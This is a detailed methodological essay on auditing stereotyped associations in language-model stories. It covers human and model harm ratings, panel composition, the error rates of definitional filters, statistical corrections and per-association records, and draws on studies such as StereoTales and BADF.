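The paper describes the harm question in two incompatible ways. According to a passage in the appendix, participants rated how acceptable each association was, from 1 for "not acceptable" to 5 for "fully acceptable", so a 5 would mean harmless. But the instructions shown to participants, which the paper reproduces, are about harmful stereotypes, and the main text is consistent with them. The link between farm work and illiteracy also scored far higher than the link between children and being students, which makes sense only if high numbers mean harm. The appendix passage is probably a mistake, but anyone who reuses the data should check the direction of the scale first.

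The instructions may also have influenced the ratings, because they gave examples with verdicts. They said people could see the link between basic education and conservative politics as reinforcing a harmful stereotype, and the panel then rated that same association as harmful. An auditor should use examples that the panel won't rate.

### From ratings to a verdict

Le Jeune and colleagues call an association harmful if its median harm rating is at least 4, which means that at least half of its raters agreed or strongly agreed. By this rule, 118 (15%) of the 784 associations they found by combining all ten languages are harmful. Their online list for separate languages has looser entry criteria and marks 265 (13%) of 2,106 associations as harmful.

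The remaining 85% count as benign, including those with a median of 3, where the panel was neutral or divided. When they compare languages, the researchers call these cases "borderline" and leave them out. In the main results, "benign" therefore means only that the panel didn't agree on harm.

A median also doesn't show how strongly the minority disagrees. The link between rural life and retirement counts as harmful even though its mean rating is 2.9, just below the neutral point. Seven ratings of 1, 1, 2, 4, 4, 4 and 4 would give that mean. Ratings of 3, 3, 3, 3, 5, 5 and 5 would have a higher mean, 3.9, but the association would count as benign. Auditors should publish the mean and spread of the ratings beside the median.

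With so few raters, chance also affects both the average ratings and the majority verdicts. The human ratings for an association had an average standard deviation of 1.00, so a mean of eight ratings has a standard error of about 0.35. If 40% of British adults would call an association harmful, a random panel of seven would still have a majority for "harmful" about 29% of the time.

Some associations probably rank high because they happened to get strict raters. The link between living in a city and having no children has a mean harm rating of 4.29, the fifth highest and above the 3.86 for the link between Jewish characters and finance. An auditor should have a larger panel rate such an association again before making it a headline finding.

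The direction of the sentence may also affect the rating. The panel gave a mean of 3.88 to the association from women to administrative work and 3.3 to the reverse. For non-binary characters and the arts, the means were 3.88 and 3.2. A sentence that begins with the group may sound more like a claim about the group. But the two directions for Muslims and basic education received almost the same rating, so the effect is far from certain. The safest approach is to have the panel rate the direction the audit measured.

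### Testing a "drop it if factual" rule

An auditor might shorten a long list by deleting every association that the panel considers frequent in the real world, on the grounds that it only reflects reality. Le Jeune and colleagues published the panel's opinions on the 50 harmful associations with the highest harm ratings and the 50 benign ones with the lowest, so readers can check which of these 100 the rule would delete.

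| Panel's opinion on whether the pattern is frequent | 50 most harmful | 50 least harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 26 | 29 |
| Not frequent | 18 | 13 |
| Undecided | 6 | 8 |

The rule would delete 26 of the 50 most harmful associations and 29 of the 50 least harmful. This would raise the share of harmful associations from 50% to 53% (24 of the remaining 45 entries). Deleting entries at random would do almost as well, since it would leave the share at about 50%.

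The rule would also delete the most widespread harmful associations. Harmful associations that the panel considered frequent appear in an average of 7.9 of the 23 models, compared with 3.6 for those it considered infrequent. Four of the 50 appear in every model: low income with basic education, manual work with basic education, non-binary people with the arts, and poor health with disability. The panel considered all four frequent, so the rule would delete them.

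It would also delete the link between agricultural work and illiteracy, which has the highest harm rating. A developer who saw only the shortened list wouldn't learn that five models portray farm workers this way.

The link between Jewish characters and finance would stay on the list, but only because most of the few people who rated it didn't believe it. A panel that accepted the stereotype would have called the pattern frequent, and the rule would have removed it. The rule is therefore more likely to remove a stereotype from the list when more people believe it.

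The link between children and homelessness would also stay. Five models produced it, and the panel considered it infrequent and nearly harmless, with a mean harm rating of 1.57. The low rating makes sense because there is no common prejudice that children tend to be homeless. But an unrealistic pattern can be a fault even if it isn't a harmful stereotype, and this one may mislead readers about how many children are homeless.

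This association may also come from the recording rules. The options for housing were homeowner, renter and homeless, and a child living with parents is arguably none of these. If the extractors recorded such children as "unknown", homeless children would be over-represented among the rest. The panel couldn't have noticed this without seeing the stories.

### Why a realism vote is not a statistic

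Participants were told to answer the realism question from their own beliefs about what data would show. The question named no country or period, so one person could have been thinking of British farms and another of farms worldwide. The meaning of "frequent" was also unclear. The descriptions compared groups, but a rater could easily have answered a different question, such as whether most farm workers are illiterate.

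The answers about illiteracy suggest that this happened. The panel considered the link between low income and illiteracy infrequent, although illiteracy is surely more common among the poor than the rich in most countries. Yet it accepted the links between illiteracy and both poor health and manual work. Each association had a mostly different set of raters, which may explain some of the inconsistency.

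Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* that beliefs about what is realistic can themselves come from stereotypes. They asked a model to play people of different races, genders and political views and to choose between two actions in everyday situations. They collected 506 cases in which the groups' choices differed. Then 500 US adults compared pairs of these cases and picked the one in each pair that more deserved a bias review.

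The researchers analysed 451 written explanations from 88 of the participants. Thirteen used a stereotype to defend a difference between groups, and nine rejected a difference because it contradicted a stereotype. In one case, male characters called their children's caregivers more often than female characters did, and a participant objected that the numbers seemed off because women are more attentive to children. A panel like this could mark a portrayal as unrealistic just because it contradicts a stereotype.

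Participants also disagreed about the same behaviour. Female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren because a stranger was at the door. One participant complained that the model made women look scared, while another thought the behaviour fitted how women would act.

When several participants saw the same pair of cases, they agreed on which deserved review only 52.9% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Even so, their combined choices put 70 of the 306 cases clearly above or below average, while randomly shuffled choices put about 17 there. Averages can therefore be informative even when individual answers are unreliable. The British raters may have agreed more, because they were rating harm rather than choosing priorities.

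Where official statistics exist, the auditor should use them to decide whether a pattern is real. The panel's vote is still worth reporting as a record of what its members believe. If most of the panel calls a pattern frequent and the statistics show that it isn't, the auditor has found a false stereotype that many people hold, and readers are unlikely to notice anything wrong in stories that repeat it.

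### What one country's panel can miss

The British panel was 89.9% White, 4.0% Black, 3.2% Asian and 2.8% mixed. If eight randomly chosen panelists rated each association, about 43% of the associations had only White raters and 72% had no Black rater. Probably, then, no Black person rated the harm of the association between sub-Saharan African origin and farm work.

Smaller groups had even less say. Jewish people are about 0.5% of the population of England and Wales, so a typical panel of 247 would include one Jewish person, who would rate 50 of the 1,580 associations.

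Le Jeune and colleagues deliberately used only British raters. They argue that raters from cultures with opposing views of a stereotype would give polarised ratings, weakening the signal, and that a uniform panel provides a consistent reference point. They accept that British raters may not recognise stereotypes that are harmful elsewhere, so they describe their counts of harmful associations as lower bounds, especially for languages other than English.

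Wanting a consistent reference point is reasonable, but polarised ratings are also a finding. If Dutch and Indian raters disagree about an association, a developer who serves both countries needs to know. A separate panel for each country would keep each set of ratings consistent and still show the disagreement.

The counts may not be lower bounds either, because outsiders can see harm where the group concerned doesn't. The British ratings can't show whether non-binary readers would welcome a link with the arts or find it tiresome.

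A majority can also outvote the people who notice a problem. In one of the American cases, all 20 non-binary characters made their own name tags instead of taking printed ones. This portrays a varied group as very uniform, but the case ranked 276th of 306 for review, and cases about gender identity had the lowest priority overall. Alexander and colleagues recommend recruiting people from the communities the cases portray and keeping dissenting interpretations alongside the rankings.

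For the same reason, an auditor shouldn't just add a few members of a minority to a general panel and average the results. Suppose Jewish raters give an association a mean of 4.6 and everyone else gives it 3.2. If 5% of the panel is Jewish, the overall mean is 3.27, which hides the disagreement. The auditor should report the two means separately.

### Using models as judges

Auditors already use models to judge associations, for example in BADF's exclusivity filter. To see how well models can judge harm, Le Jeune and colleagues gave the panel's instructions and questions to the 23 models that had written the stories. Each model rated every association three times.

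The researchers then compared the models' average rating of each association with the panel's. The Spearman correlation, which like Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, was 0.62, and the ordinary (Pearson) correlation was 0.64. Individual models agreed less with the panel, with Pearson correlations from 0.46 for Grok 4 to 0.59 for Qwen3.5 27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

These figures are better than they look, because the panel's averages contain a lot of noise. The averages had a standard deviation of 0.59 across associations, which is a variance of about 0.35. With eight raters per association, random differences between raters account for about 0.13 of that (1.00² ÷ 7.9). Even a judge who knew the true average opinion of the British public could therefore reach a correlation of only about 0.8:

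√(1 − 0.13 ÷ 0.35) ≈ 0.8

The models did less well at sorting associations into harmful and benign. Their verdicts matched the panel's in 61% to 85% of cases, depending on the model. But only 15% of the associations in the combined list are harmful, so a judge that called everything benign would match the panel 85% of the time.

Some models also give higher harm ratings than others. Based on the relationship the researchers fitted between each model's ratings and human ratings, an association that people rated 4 on average would get about 4.1 from GPT-5 Nano and 3.2 from Gemini 3.1 Pro. With a cut-off of 4, the association would count as harmful using GPT-5 Nano but not using Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though the two models rank associations about equally well. An auditor should therefore have people rate a sample and use those ratings to choose a cut-off for each model.

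The models agreed with each other more than the human raters did. Their ratings of a typical association had a standard deviation of 0.61, compared with 1.00 for people. The models may agree because they learned from similar text, so agreement alone doesn't show that their ratings are dependable. Adding more models averages out their individual errors but not the errors they share.

### Where models are too lenient or too strict

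On average, the models rated associations 0.11 points lower than people did, but the gap depended on the attribute. Models gave significantly lower ratings than people to associations involving age, marital status, political orientation, education, urban or rural life, employment, income, religion and immigration status, with average gaps of 0.13 to 0.31 points. They gave higher ratings to associations involving gender (by 0.12 points) and whether a character is cisgender or transgender (by 0.15 points).

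Some of these differences only reflect the models' general leniency. Models underrate attributes by 0.11 points on average, so an attribute they underrate by 0.13 is hardly different, while gender is 0.23 points above that average. All the gaps are small on a five-point scale, so they matter mainly for associations close to the cut-off. Still, the pattern seems to be real, since it remained when the researchers adjusted for each model's overall severity and was similar for American, European and Chinese developers.

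Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that models are cautious about gender because fairness research and safety training have concentrated on it. Alternatively, the British panel may have been unusually sensitive to class or unusually relaxed about gender. The researchers acknowledge that a different panel would probably produce a different list of attributes. "Underrate" here means only that the models gave lower ratings than this panel, whose ratings may also be wrong.

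The leniency is still a practical problem. Education, employment and income are among the attributes with the most harmful associations, and the models underrate the harm of all three. A developer who relied on a model to filter out its own stereotypes could miss harmful ones about these attributes.

### Asking a model about its own patterns

In an earlier project, *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models in English, French and Spanish, asking each to judge only its own associations. The models wrote stories about characters in situations such as a job interview or a painting class, and the researchers measured which attributes occurred together. They then described each model's associations back to it and asked whether those associations were harmful stereotypes.

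If the model answered that an association was not a stereotype, the researchers counted it as *self-coherent*. The score is the share of associations that the model accepts:

self-coherency = associations the model accepts ÷ all associations found in its stories

A model that accepts 15 of its 20 associations has a score of 75%. The researchers considered anything above 70% good.

Scores were above 70% for associations involving disability, immigration status and whether a character is cisgender or transgender. They were lower for gender, religion and professional field, where models often rejected patterns from their own stories. The researchers conclude that safety training has changed how models talk about stereotypes more than how they write stories. The newer models in StereoTales show the same gap. All 23 produced associations that they rated as harmful themselves.

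The two projects overlap on four attributes for which both reported a clear result.

| Attribute | Self-coherency in Phare | Models' harm ratings in StereoTales, compared with the panel's |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration status | High | Lower |
| Gender | Low | Higher |
| Cisgender or transgender | High | Higher |
| Religion | Low | Lower |

The high self-coherency for immigration status could reflect leniency, since models accept their own patterns and also rate content as less harmful than people do. The gender results fit the idea that models have learned to be cautious about gender. The other two attributes don't fit either explanation. The projects used different models, associations and wording, so the comparison can't explain these results.

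### Why self-agreement doesn't make a pattern factual

Self-coherence doesn't show that an association is a fact. Phare asked about stereotypes, not frequency, so a "no" isn't even a claim that the pattern is common.

Asking the model directly about frequency wouldn't solve the problem, because its answer and its stories come from the same training. Suppose 10% of a group works in finance, but the model has learned a figure of 30% from its training text. It may give 30% of the group's characters a job in finance and, when asked, rate that share as realistic.

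If a model rejects a pattern found in its own text, that is weak evidence that the pattern is false. A model trained to be careful about gender may label the link between women and administrative work a stereotype, even though the link matches employment figures in many countries.

A high self-coherence score isn't necessarily good either. A model that links Jewish characters with finance and rates the link as acceptable scores higher than one that makes the same link but rates it as unacceptable. The score is useful for finding patterns that a model produces but rejects when asked. A developer may be able to use the model's own ratings to address those patterns, for example by having it review drafts. For patterns that the model accepts, the auditor needs evidence from outside the model.

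### Choosing the judges

StereoTales compared only lay raters and models, so this table's rows for experts and affected communities are based on general reasoning instead of measurements.

| Judges | Cost | Coverage | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, such as historians of antisemitism | High for each association | A few associations in depth, including their history | Judging confidently outside their own field |
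| People from the groups portrayed | Moderate to high, because each group needs its own panel | Associations about their own group, including insults that outsiders don't recognise | Treating the volunteers' views as those of the whole group |
| Lay panel | Low | Every association on a closed list, with a few ratings each | Accepting familiar stereotypes as facts and missing unfamiliar ones |
| Language models | Very low | Thousands of associations in many languages | Sharing the blind spots of the model under audit |

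A lay panel is cheaper than auditors might expect. The 247 British participants received the UK minimum wage. If each took the median time, they worked about 64 hours in total, for roughly £800 before the platform's fees. For a closed list of 1,580 associations, auditors have little reason to save that money by using a model instead.

Models are more useful when an audit extracts concepts freely and ends up with many thousands of them. The auditor can have several models rate the whole list, then send a human panel everything rated above a low cut-off and a random sample of the rest. The sample shows how many harmful associations the models miss. It should include plenty of associations about income, education and employment, where models tend to be lenient.

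People from the groups portrayed should then rate the associations about their own group, including some that the lay panel considered harmless. If the audit covers several countries, each group needs raters from more than one of them, since a Muslim reader in Britain and one in India may face different stereotypes.

Experts' time is best spent on the associations that the other judges disagree about. A historian may recognise an old slander behind an association that most raters consider harmless, and a labour economist may know that a pattern the panel called frequent disappeared 30 years ago.

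## Measuring the errors of the filter

Decisions about which associations to remove from an audit will sometimes be wrong, so the auditor has to estimate how often and in which direction. Pan and colleagues did part of this for BADF's exclusivity filter, in which a language model removes concepts that could apply to only one group. They hand-labelled a random sample of 100 concepts that had passed the statistical tests and found that the filter was 98% accurate.

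The filter made two mistakes in a sample of 100. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 93.0% to 99.4%, calculated by Wilson's method, which works well for percentages close to 100. On a list of 1,000 concepts, the filter could make between about six and 70 mistakes.

### What the 98% leaves open

Pan and colleagues don't report how many of the 100 concepts were exclusive. If only two were, a filter that never removed anything would also have scored 98%. If four were and the filter caught them all, that would still be weak evidence, because the 95% interval for four out of four starts at 51%.

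They also don't report whether each of the two mistakes deleted a stereotype or left in a definition. This matters because recovering a deleted stereotype is harder than spotting a leftover definition.

When Le Jeune and colleagues checked StereoTales's extractors, they separated "unknown" answers from wrong values. The extractors agreed with human readers 73% of the time on both marital status and professional field. In every disagreement about marital status, the extractors answered "unknown", while in half of those about professional field they gave a wrong value. Wrong values are more likely than "unknown" answers to create an association that isn't in the stories.

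A third gap is that the labellers don't report how often they agreed. They were the people who built BADF's filter, and they labelled the sample independently. If two labellers disagreed on five of the 100 concepts, the labels would be too uncertain to tell a 98% filter from a 95% one.

### Precision and recall

A filter can be 98% accurate and still do its main job badly. Suppose, for example, that 40 of 1,000 concepts are definitional.

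| | Filter removes | Filter keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitional | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Not definitional | 5 | 955 | 960 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The filter classifies 25 + 955 = 980 concepts correctly, so its accuracy is 98%. Its *recall*, the share of definitional concepts that it removes, is 25 ÷ 40, or 62.5%. Its *precision*, the share of its removals that are correct, is 25 ÷ 30, or 83.3%. A filter that removed nothing would have an accuracy of 96% and a recall of zero.

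In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend a measure that isn't inflated when one class is rare. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and *specificity*. Specificity here is the share of non-definitional concepts that the filter keeps (955 ÷ 960, or 99.5%). The filter in the table has a balanced accuracy of 81%, while one that removed nothing would have 50%.

Balanced accuracy weights the false positive and false negative rates equally, which may not suit an audit. Collot and colleagues compare two judges that looked for policy violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which were violations. Judge A caught 76% of them and raised 133 false alarms, while Judge B caught 57% and raised 69. Collot and colleagues prefer Judge A because they want to compare how often different models violate the policy. If the judges were used to delete associations from an audit, Judge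 A would wrongly delete almost twice as many as Judge B. An auditor who considers deleting a stereotype worse than keeping a definition should choose Judge B, and should report recall and precision separately so that readers can see the trade-off.

### Drawing the validation sample

The auditor should check the removed and the kept concepts separately. In the example, the filter removed only 30 concepts, so people can read all of them and find the five mistakes. This gives the exact precision and lets the auditor put those five concepts back.

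Recall is harder to measure because the 15 missed concepts are scattered among 970. A random sample of 100 kept concepts has about a one in five chance of containing none of them. With a sample of 400, the auditor might find six, which suggests a total of about 15 (6 × 970 ÷ 400). The 95% interval for that total runs from about 7 to 31, so recall could be from 45% to 78%.

Sampling may not be worth the trouble for a list this short, since one person can label 1,000 phrases in under six hours at 20 seconds per phrase. It becomes useful when free extraction produces many thousands of concepts.

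If the auditor labels all the removed concepts but only some of the kept ones, dividing the number of mistakes by the number of labels gives the wrong overall error rate. The auditor would find 11 mistakes in 430 labels, or 2.6%, although the filter's real error rate is 2%. Each sampled kept concept should count as about 2.4 concepts, because it represents that many on the full list.

The auditor should also write a set of hard cases, because a random sample may contain none:

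- definitional concepts that several groups share, such as "monotheist" for Muslims
- exclusive concepts that aren't definitional, such as "had a bar mitzvah"
- ambiguous words, such as "nursing"
- tropes that people tell about one group, such as "secretly controls the banks"

The auditor can test the tropes by swapping the group's name and running the filter again. If the filter removes "secretly controls the banks" for Jewish characters but keeps it for Christian ones, the judge is treating the trope as a fact about Jewish people.

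Auditors need to report the results for the hard cases separately. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that error rates from a convenient but unrepresentative sample can make a corrected count wrong. Mixing concepts chosen for their difficulty into the random sample would cause the same problem.

### Labelling without seeing the filter's verdict

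At least two people should label each concept, including at least one who did not help design the filter. They should label by the contradiction test, not by exclusivity. The auditor should shuffle the removed and kept concepts together and hide from the labelers which ones the filter removed.

Hiding the filter's decisions from annotators matters because people tend to accept a model's suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested this with 410 annotators on subjective labelling tasks. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but their labels moved towards the model's. Scoring models against those labels raised the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall that ranges from 0 to 1) by as much as 0.56 for some labels. An auditor who asks people to approve the filter's decisions will overestimate its accuracy in the same way.

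The verdicts can still be useful after annotators have made their own judgements. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) showed annotators the model's output only at that point, then had an expert review the disagreements. In several cases the model had detected something that the annotators had overlooked.

The usual agreement figures are hard to interpret when few concepts are definitional. Suppose two people label the 1,000 concepts, and each calls 40 of them definitional, with 30 in common. They agree on 98% of the list. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance, is 0.74. Of the 50 concepts that at least one of them called definitional, they agree on only 60%. This last figure is the most informative for an audit, because those 50 are the concepts that someone might remove. If the two still disagree about a concept after discussion, it should stay on the list, marked as contested.

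### Rewording the prompt and changing the judge

The auditor should then find out how much the verdicts depend on the choice of model and prompt. The simplest check is to run the same filter again. *Rating Roulette* (2025) had models judge the same material three times. On MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers, Qwen 3 gave the same judgement all three times in only 61.3% of cases. BADF's filter uses a model from the same family, with some randomness in its answers. The filter may be steadier, because deciding whether a short phrase is exclusive is probably easier than judging a chatbot's answer, but an auditor can measure this in an afternoon.

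A filter can give the same verdict on repeated runs and still be wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama 3 8B gave identical scores on repeated runs 97.3% of the time, compared with 92.3% for Qwen2.5 7B, but Llama's scores agreed less well with human ratings than Qwen's did.

Changing the wording or the model can alter an audit's conclusions as well as individual verdicts. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and several prompts, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the strongest models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of the hypotheses. Error rates were highest, approaching 70%, for results close to the threshold of statistical significance.

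The choice of prompt explained less than 1% of the variation in this risk, so a well-meaning auditor gains little from refining the wording. But an auditor who tries several models and prompts can produce a false finding by reporting only the most convenient combination. Baumann and colleagues could do this for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect. They advise researchers to fix the model and prompt in advance and to report every combination they try.

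For a filter, three or four wordings and one additional model should be enough. One wording could ask whether the concept follows from the group's name, and another could ask whether a member of the group could lack it. The additional model should come from a different developer, because related models may make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats the correlation between judges' errors as part of their reliability. Its panel of eight judges includes Qwen3-32B, the model used in BADF's filter.

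An auditor can check for shared mistakes with simple arithmetic. If two judges each miss 15 of the 40 definitional concepts and their mistakes are unrelated, they should have about six misses in common (40 × 0.375 × 0.375). If they miss the same 14, the second judge catches only one concept that the first missed. When every version of the filter flags a concept, the auditor can remove it after a person confirms it. People can decide on the concepts that only some versions flag.

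### Correcting the count

In the example, the filter leaves 970 concepts, so an auditor who didn't correct for its errors would report 970 model-inferred associations. The true number is 970 − 15 + 5 = 960. An auditor who checked all 30 removed concepts and a sample of 400 kept ones would estimate 960, with a range of about 944 to 968.

The difference is only ten because the two kinds of error partly cancel out. The list has 20 errors, since it includes 15 definitions and lacks five real associations. After correcting the count, the auditor still has to correct the list by restoring the wrongly removed concepts and deleting any definitions found in the sample.

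Error rates from one list can also correct the count for another that nobody has labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen introduced for medical tests in 1978:

true share = (share removed + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

For the original list, this gives (0.03 + 0.9948 − 1) ÷ (0.625 + 0.9948 − 1) = 0.04, or 40 definitional concepts in 1,000, which is correct.

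If the filter removes 67 concepts from a new list of 1,000, the formula gives a definitional share of about 0.10, or about 100 definitional concepts and 900 others. Lee and colleagues build their method on recall and specificity because these needn't change with that share. On the original list, 83.3% of the removed concepts and 1.5% of the kept ones were definitional, but both percentages depend on the share, so applying them to the new list gives too low a count, about 70.

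They also give a confidence interval, which for the new list runs from about 70 to 142 definitional concepts. The interval is wide partly because recall was estimated from only 40 definitional concepts. Their rule for dividing up a labelling budget suggests labelling about four non-definitional concepts for each definitional one, whereas a random sample of this list would contain 24 for each. Auditors can find more definitional concepts with a word list, but these may be easier to recognise than typical ones and make the recall look too high.

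The formula works only if the filter makes mistakes at the same rate on both lists. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail badly. The formula's denominator measures how well a judge separates the two classes, with 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for guessing. When Mistral Large marked answers to biology questions, the denominator was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. A correction that used the same error rates for both models ranked the worse one higher with high confidence.

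A filter's errors can create a false gap between groups. Suppose a filter leaves 100 associations for women and 90 for men, but these include 14 definitional concepts for women and four for men that it should have removed. Without those errors, each group would have 86, so the filter created the whole gap. Errors would have to be very uneven to explain a gap as large as the one in BADF's one-character stories, which had 169 associations for women and 113 for men, but they could more easily explain a smaller gap. The auditor should measure error rates separately for each group, or at least for gender, race and religion, since gendered words such as "mother" have few counterparts for race.

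The error rates and the count must also use the same unit. *Catching One in Five* (2026) measured a judge's recall on patterns of failure in customer conversations, and cautions against using that recall to correct a count of individual turns. BADF can list one concept under ten location categories, so a single wrong verdict may affect ten entries, and error rates per concept shouldn't be used to correct a count of entries.

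*Catching One in Five* also warns about judges that find nothing. If a filter with low recall removes no concepts, the list may contain no definitional concepts or many, and only human labels can show which.

Auditors can follow the example of *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the same formula to estimate how often pairs of reviewers made similar points about a scientific paper. It reports the raw counts behind its judge's recall (61 of 70) and specificity (91 of 94), and a confidence interval that allows for errors in both. It also acknowledges that these rates were measured on pairs that involved AI reviews, and that nobody had tested whether they hold for pairs of human reviewers.

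### When merging hides a stereotype

Some errors happen before filtering. BADF merges phrases with similar meanings, picks one of them at random as the label, and gives only that label to the filter. Suppose 60 stories about women contain "is a woman", 40 contain "ladylike", and BADF merges the two phrases. The filter removes all 100 mentions if the label is "is a woman", including the 40 that repeat a stereotype. If the label is "ladylike", all 100 stay, and the stereotype looks two and a half times as common as it is.

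Pan and colleagues found no mixed groups in the 50 stories they checked, but the risk of such errors grows quickly with the number of stories. At ten concepts per story, 50 stories contain about 125,000 pairs of concepts that a program could wrongly merge, and 10,000 stories contain about 5 billion, though many pairs would be repeats.

The similarity threshold of 0.63 is another reason to check. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) describes a rating scale on which 0.6 means that two texts are roughly equivalent but differ in some important information. An embedding model's scores don't match that scale exactly, but two texts that score near 0.63 could easily differ in the information that separates a definition from a stereotype.

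A higher threshold doesn't fully solve the problem, because opposites often have similar embeddings. Tosun and Ezerceli (2026) report in *Beyond Cosine Similarity* that raising the threshold often fails to separate them. Merging "supports a friend" with "receives support from a friend" would be especially damaging in an audit of gender, because it would erase the difference between helping and being helped.

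The best protection is to filter before merging, so that the judge sees every wording. If this takes too many calls to the model, the auditor can merge first, keep the original wordings with each group, and run the filter on the wordings in the groups that were removed or made the final list. If wordings in the same group get different verdicts, the group probably mixes a definition with something else, and a person should split it. This check will usually miss merged opposites, such as giving and receiving support, because they tend to get the same verdict, so the auditor also needs to read the least similar pair of wordings in each large group. Repeating the merging with different random labels and a few thresholds will show which associations appear or vanish by chance.

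### A record for each association

Readers can check an auditor's decisions only if the audit publishes the evidence for each one. A spreadsheet with one row per association is enough, as long as it includes the associations the auditor removed. The record below is for an invented audit of 1,000 stories about women and 1,000 about men.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Wording | Woman → administrative work. The prompt gives the gender and the model adds the job. Merged from "secretary", "receptionist" and "office assistant" |
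| Counts | 252 of 840 employed women (30%), 43 of 860 employed men (5%) |
| Category | Model-inferred. The direction matches official figures, but the size does not |
| Reason | "A woman who does not do administrative work" is not a contradiction. Both labellers agreed |
| Source of statistic | National labour force survey, 2025, employed adults: 15% of women, 5% of men |
| Standard applied | No exaggeration, chosen before the results. Fails, with an exaggeration factor of 2 |
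| Harm judgement | Median of 4 out of 5 from 20 raters |
| Definitional filter | Listed with or without it. Two models and three prompts all kept it |
| Minimum lift of 2 | Listed only without it, since the lift is 1.7 |
| Deleting what raters call frequent | Listed only without it |
| Merging | One entry with it. Three without it: secretary (131 women, 20 men), receptionist (84 and 14), office assistant (37 and 9) |

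The last four rows show which results depend on the auditor's choices. Here, a minimum lift of 2 would remove the association, although the model gives women these jobs six times as often as men. A reader who saw this in row after row would soon notice that the rule doesn't suit a comparison of two groups.

The StereoTales entry that Le Jeune and colleagues published for the same association contains part of such a record. It gives the direction, the panel's ratings and the names of the three models that produced the association (Qwen 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Grok 4). It has no story counts, but an auditor can calculate them from the stories and extracted attributes, which the researchers have released. The auditor would also have to add an official statistic.
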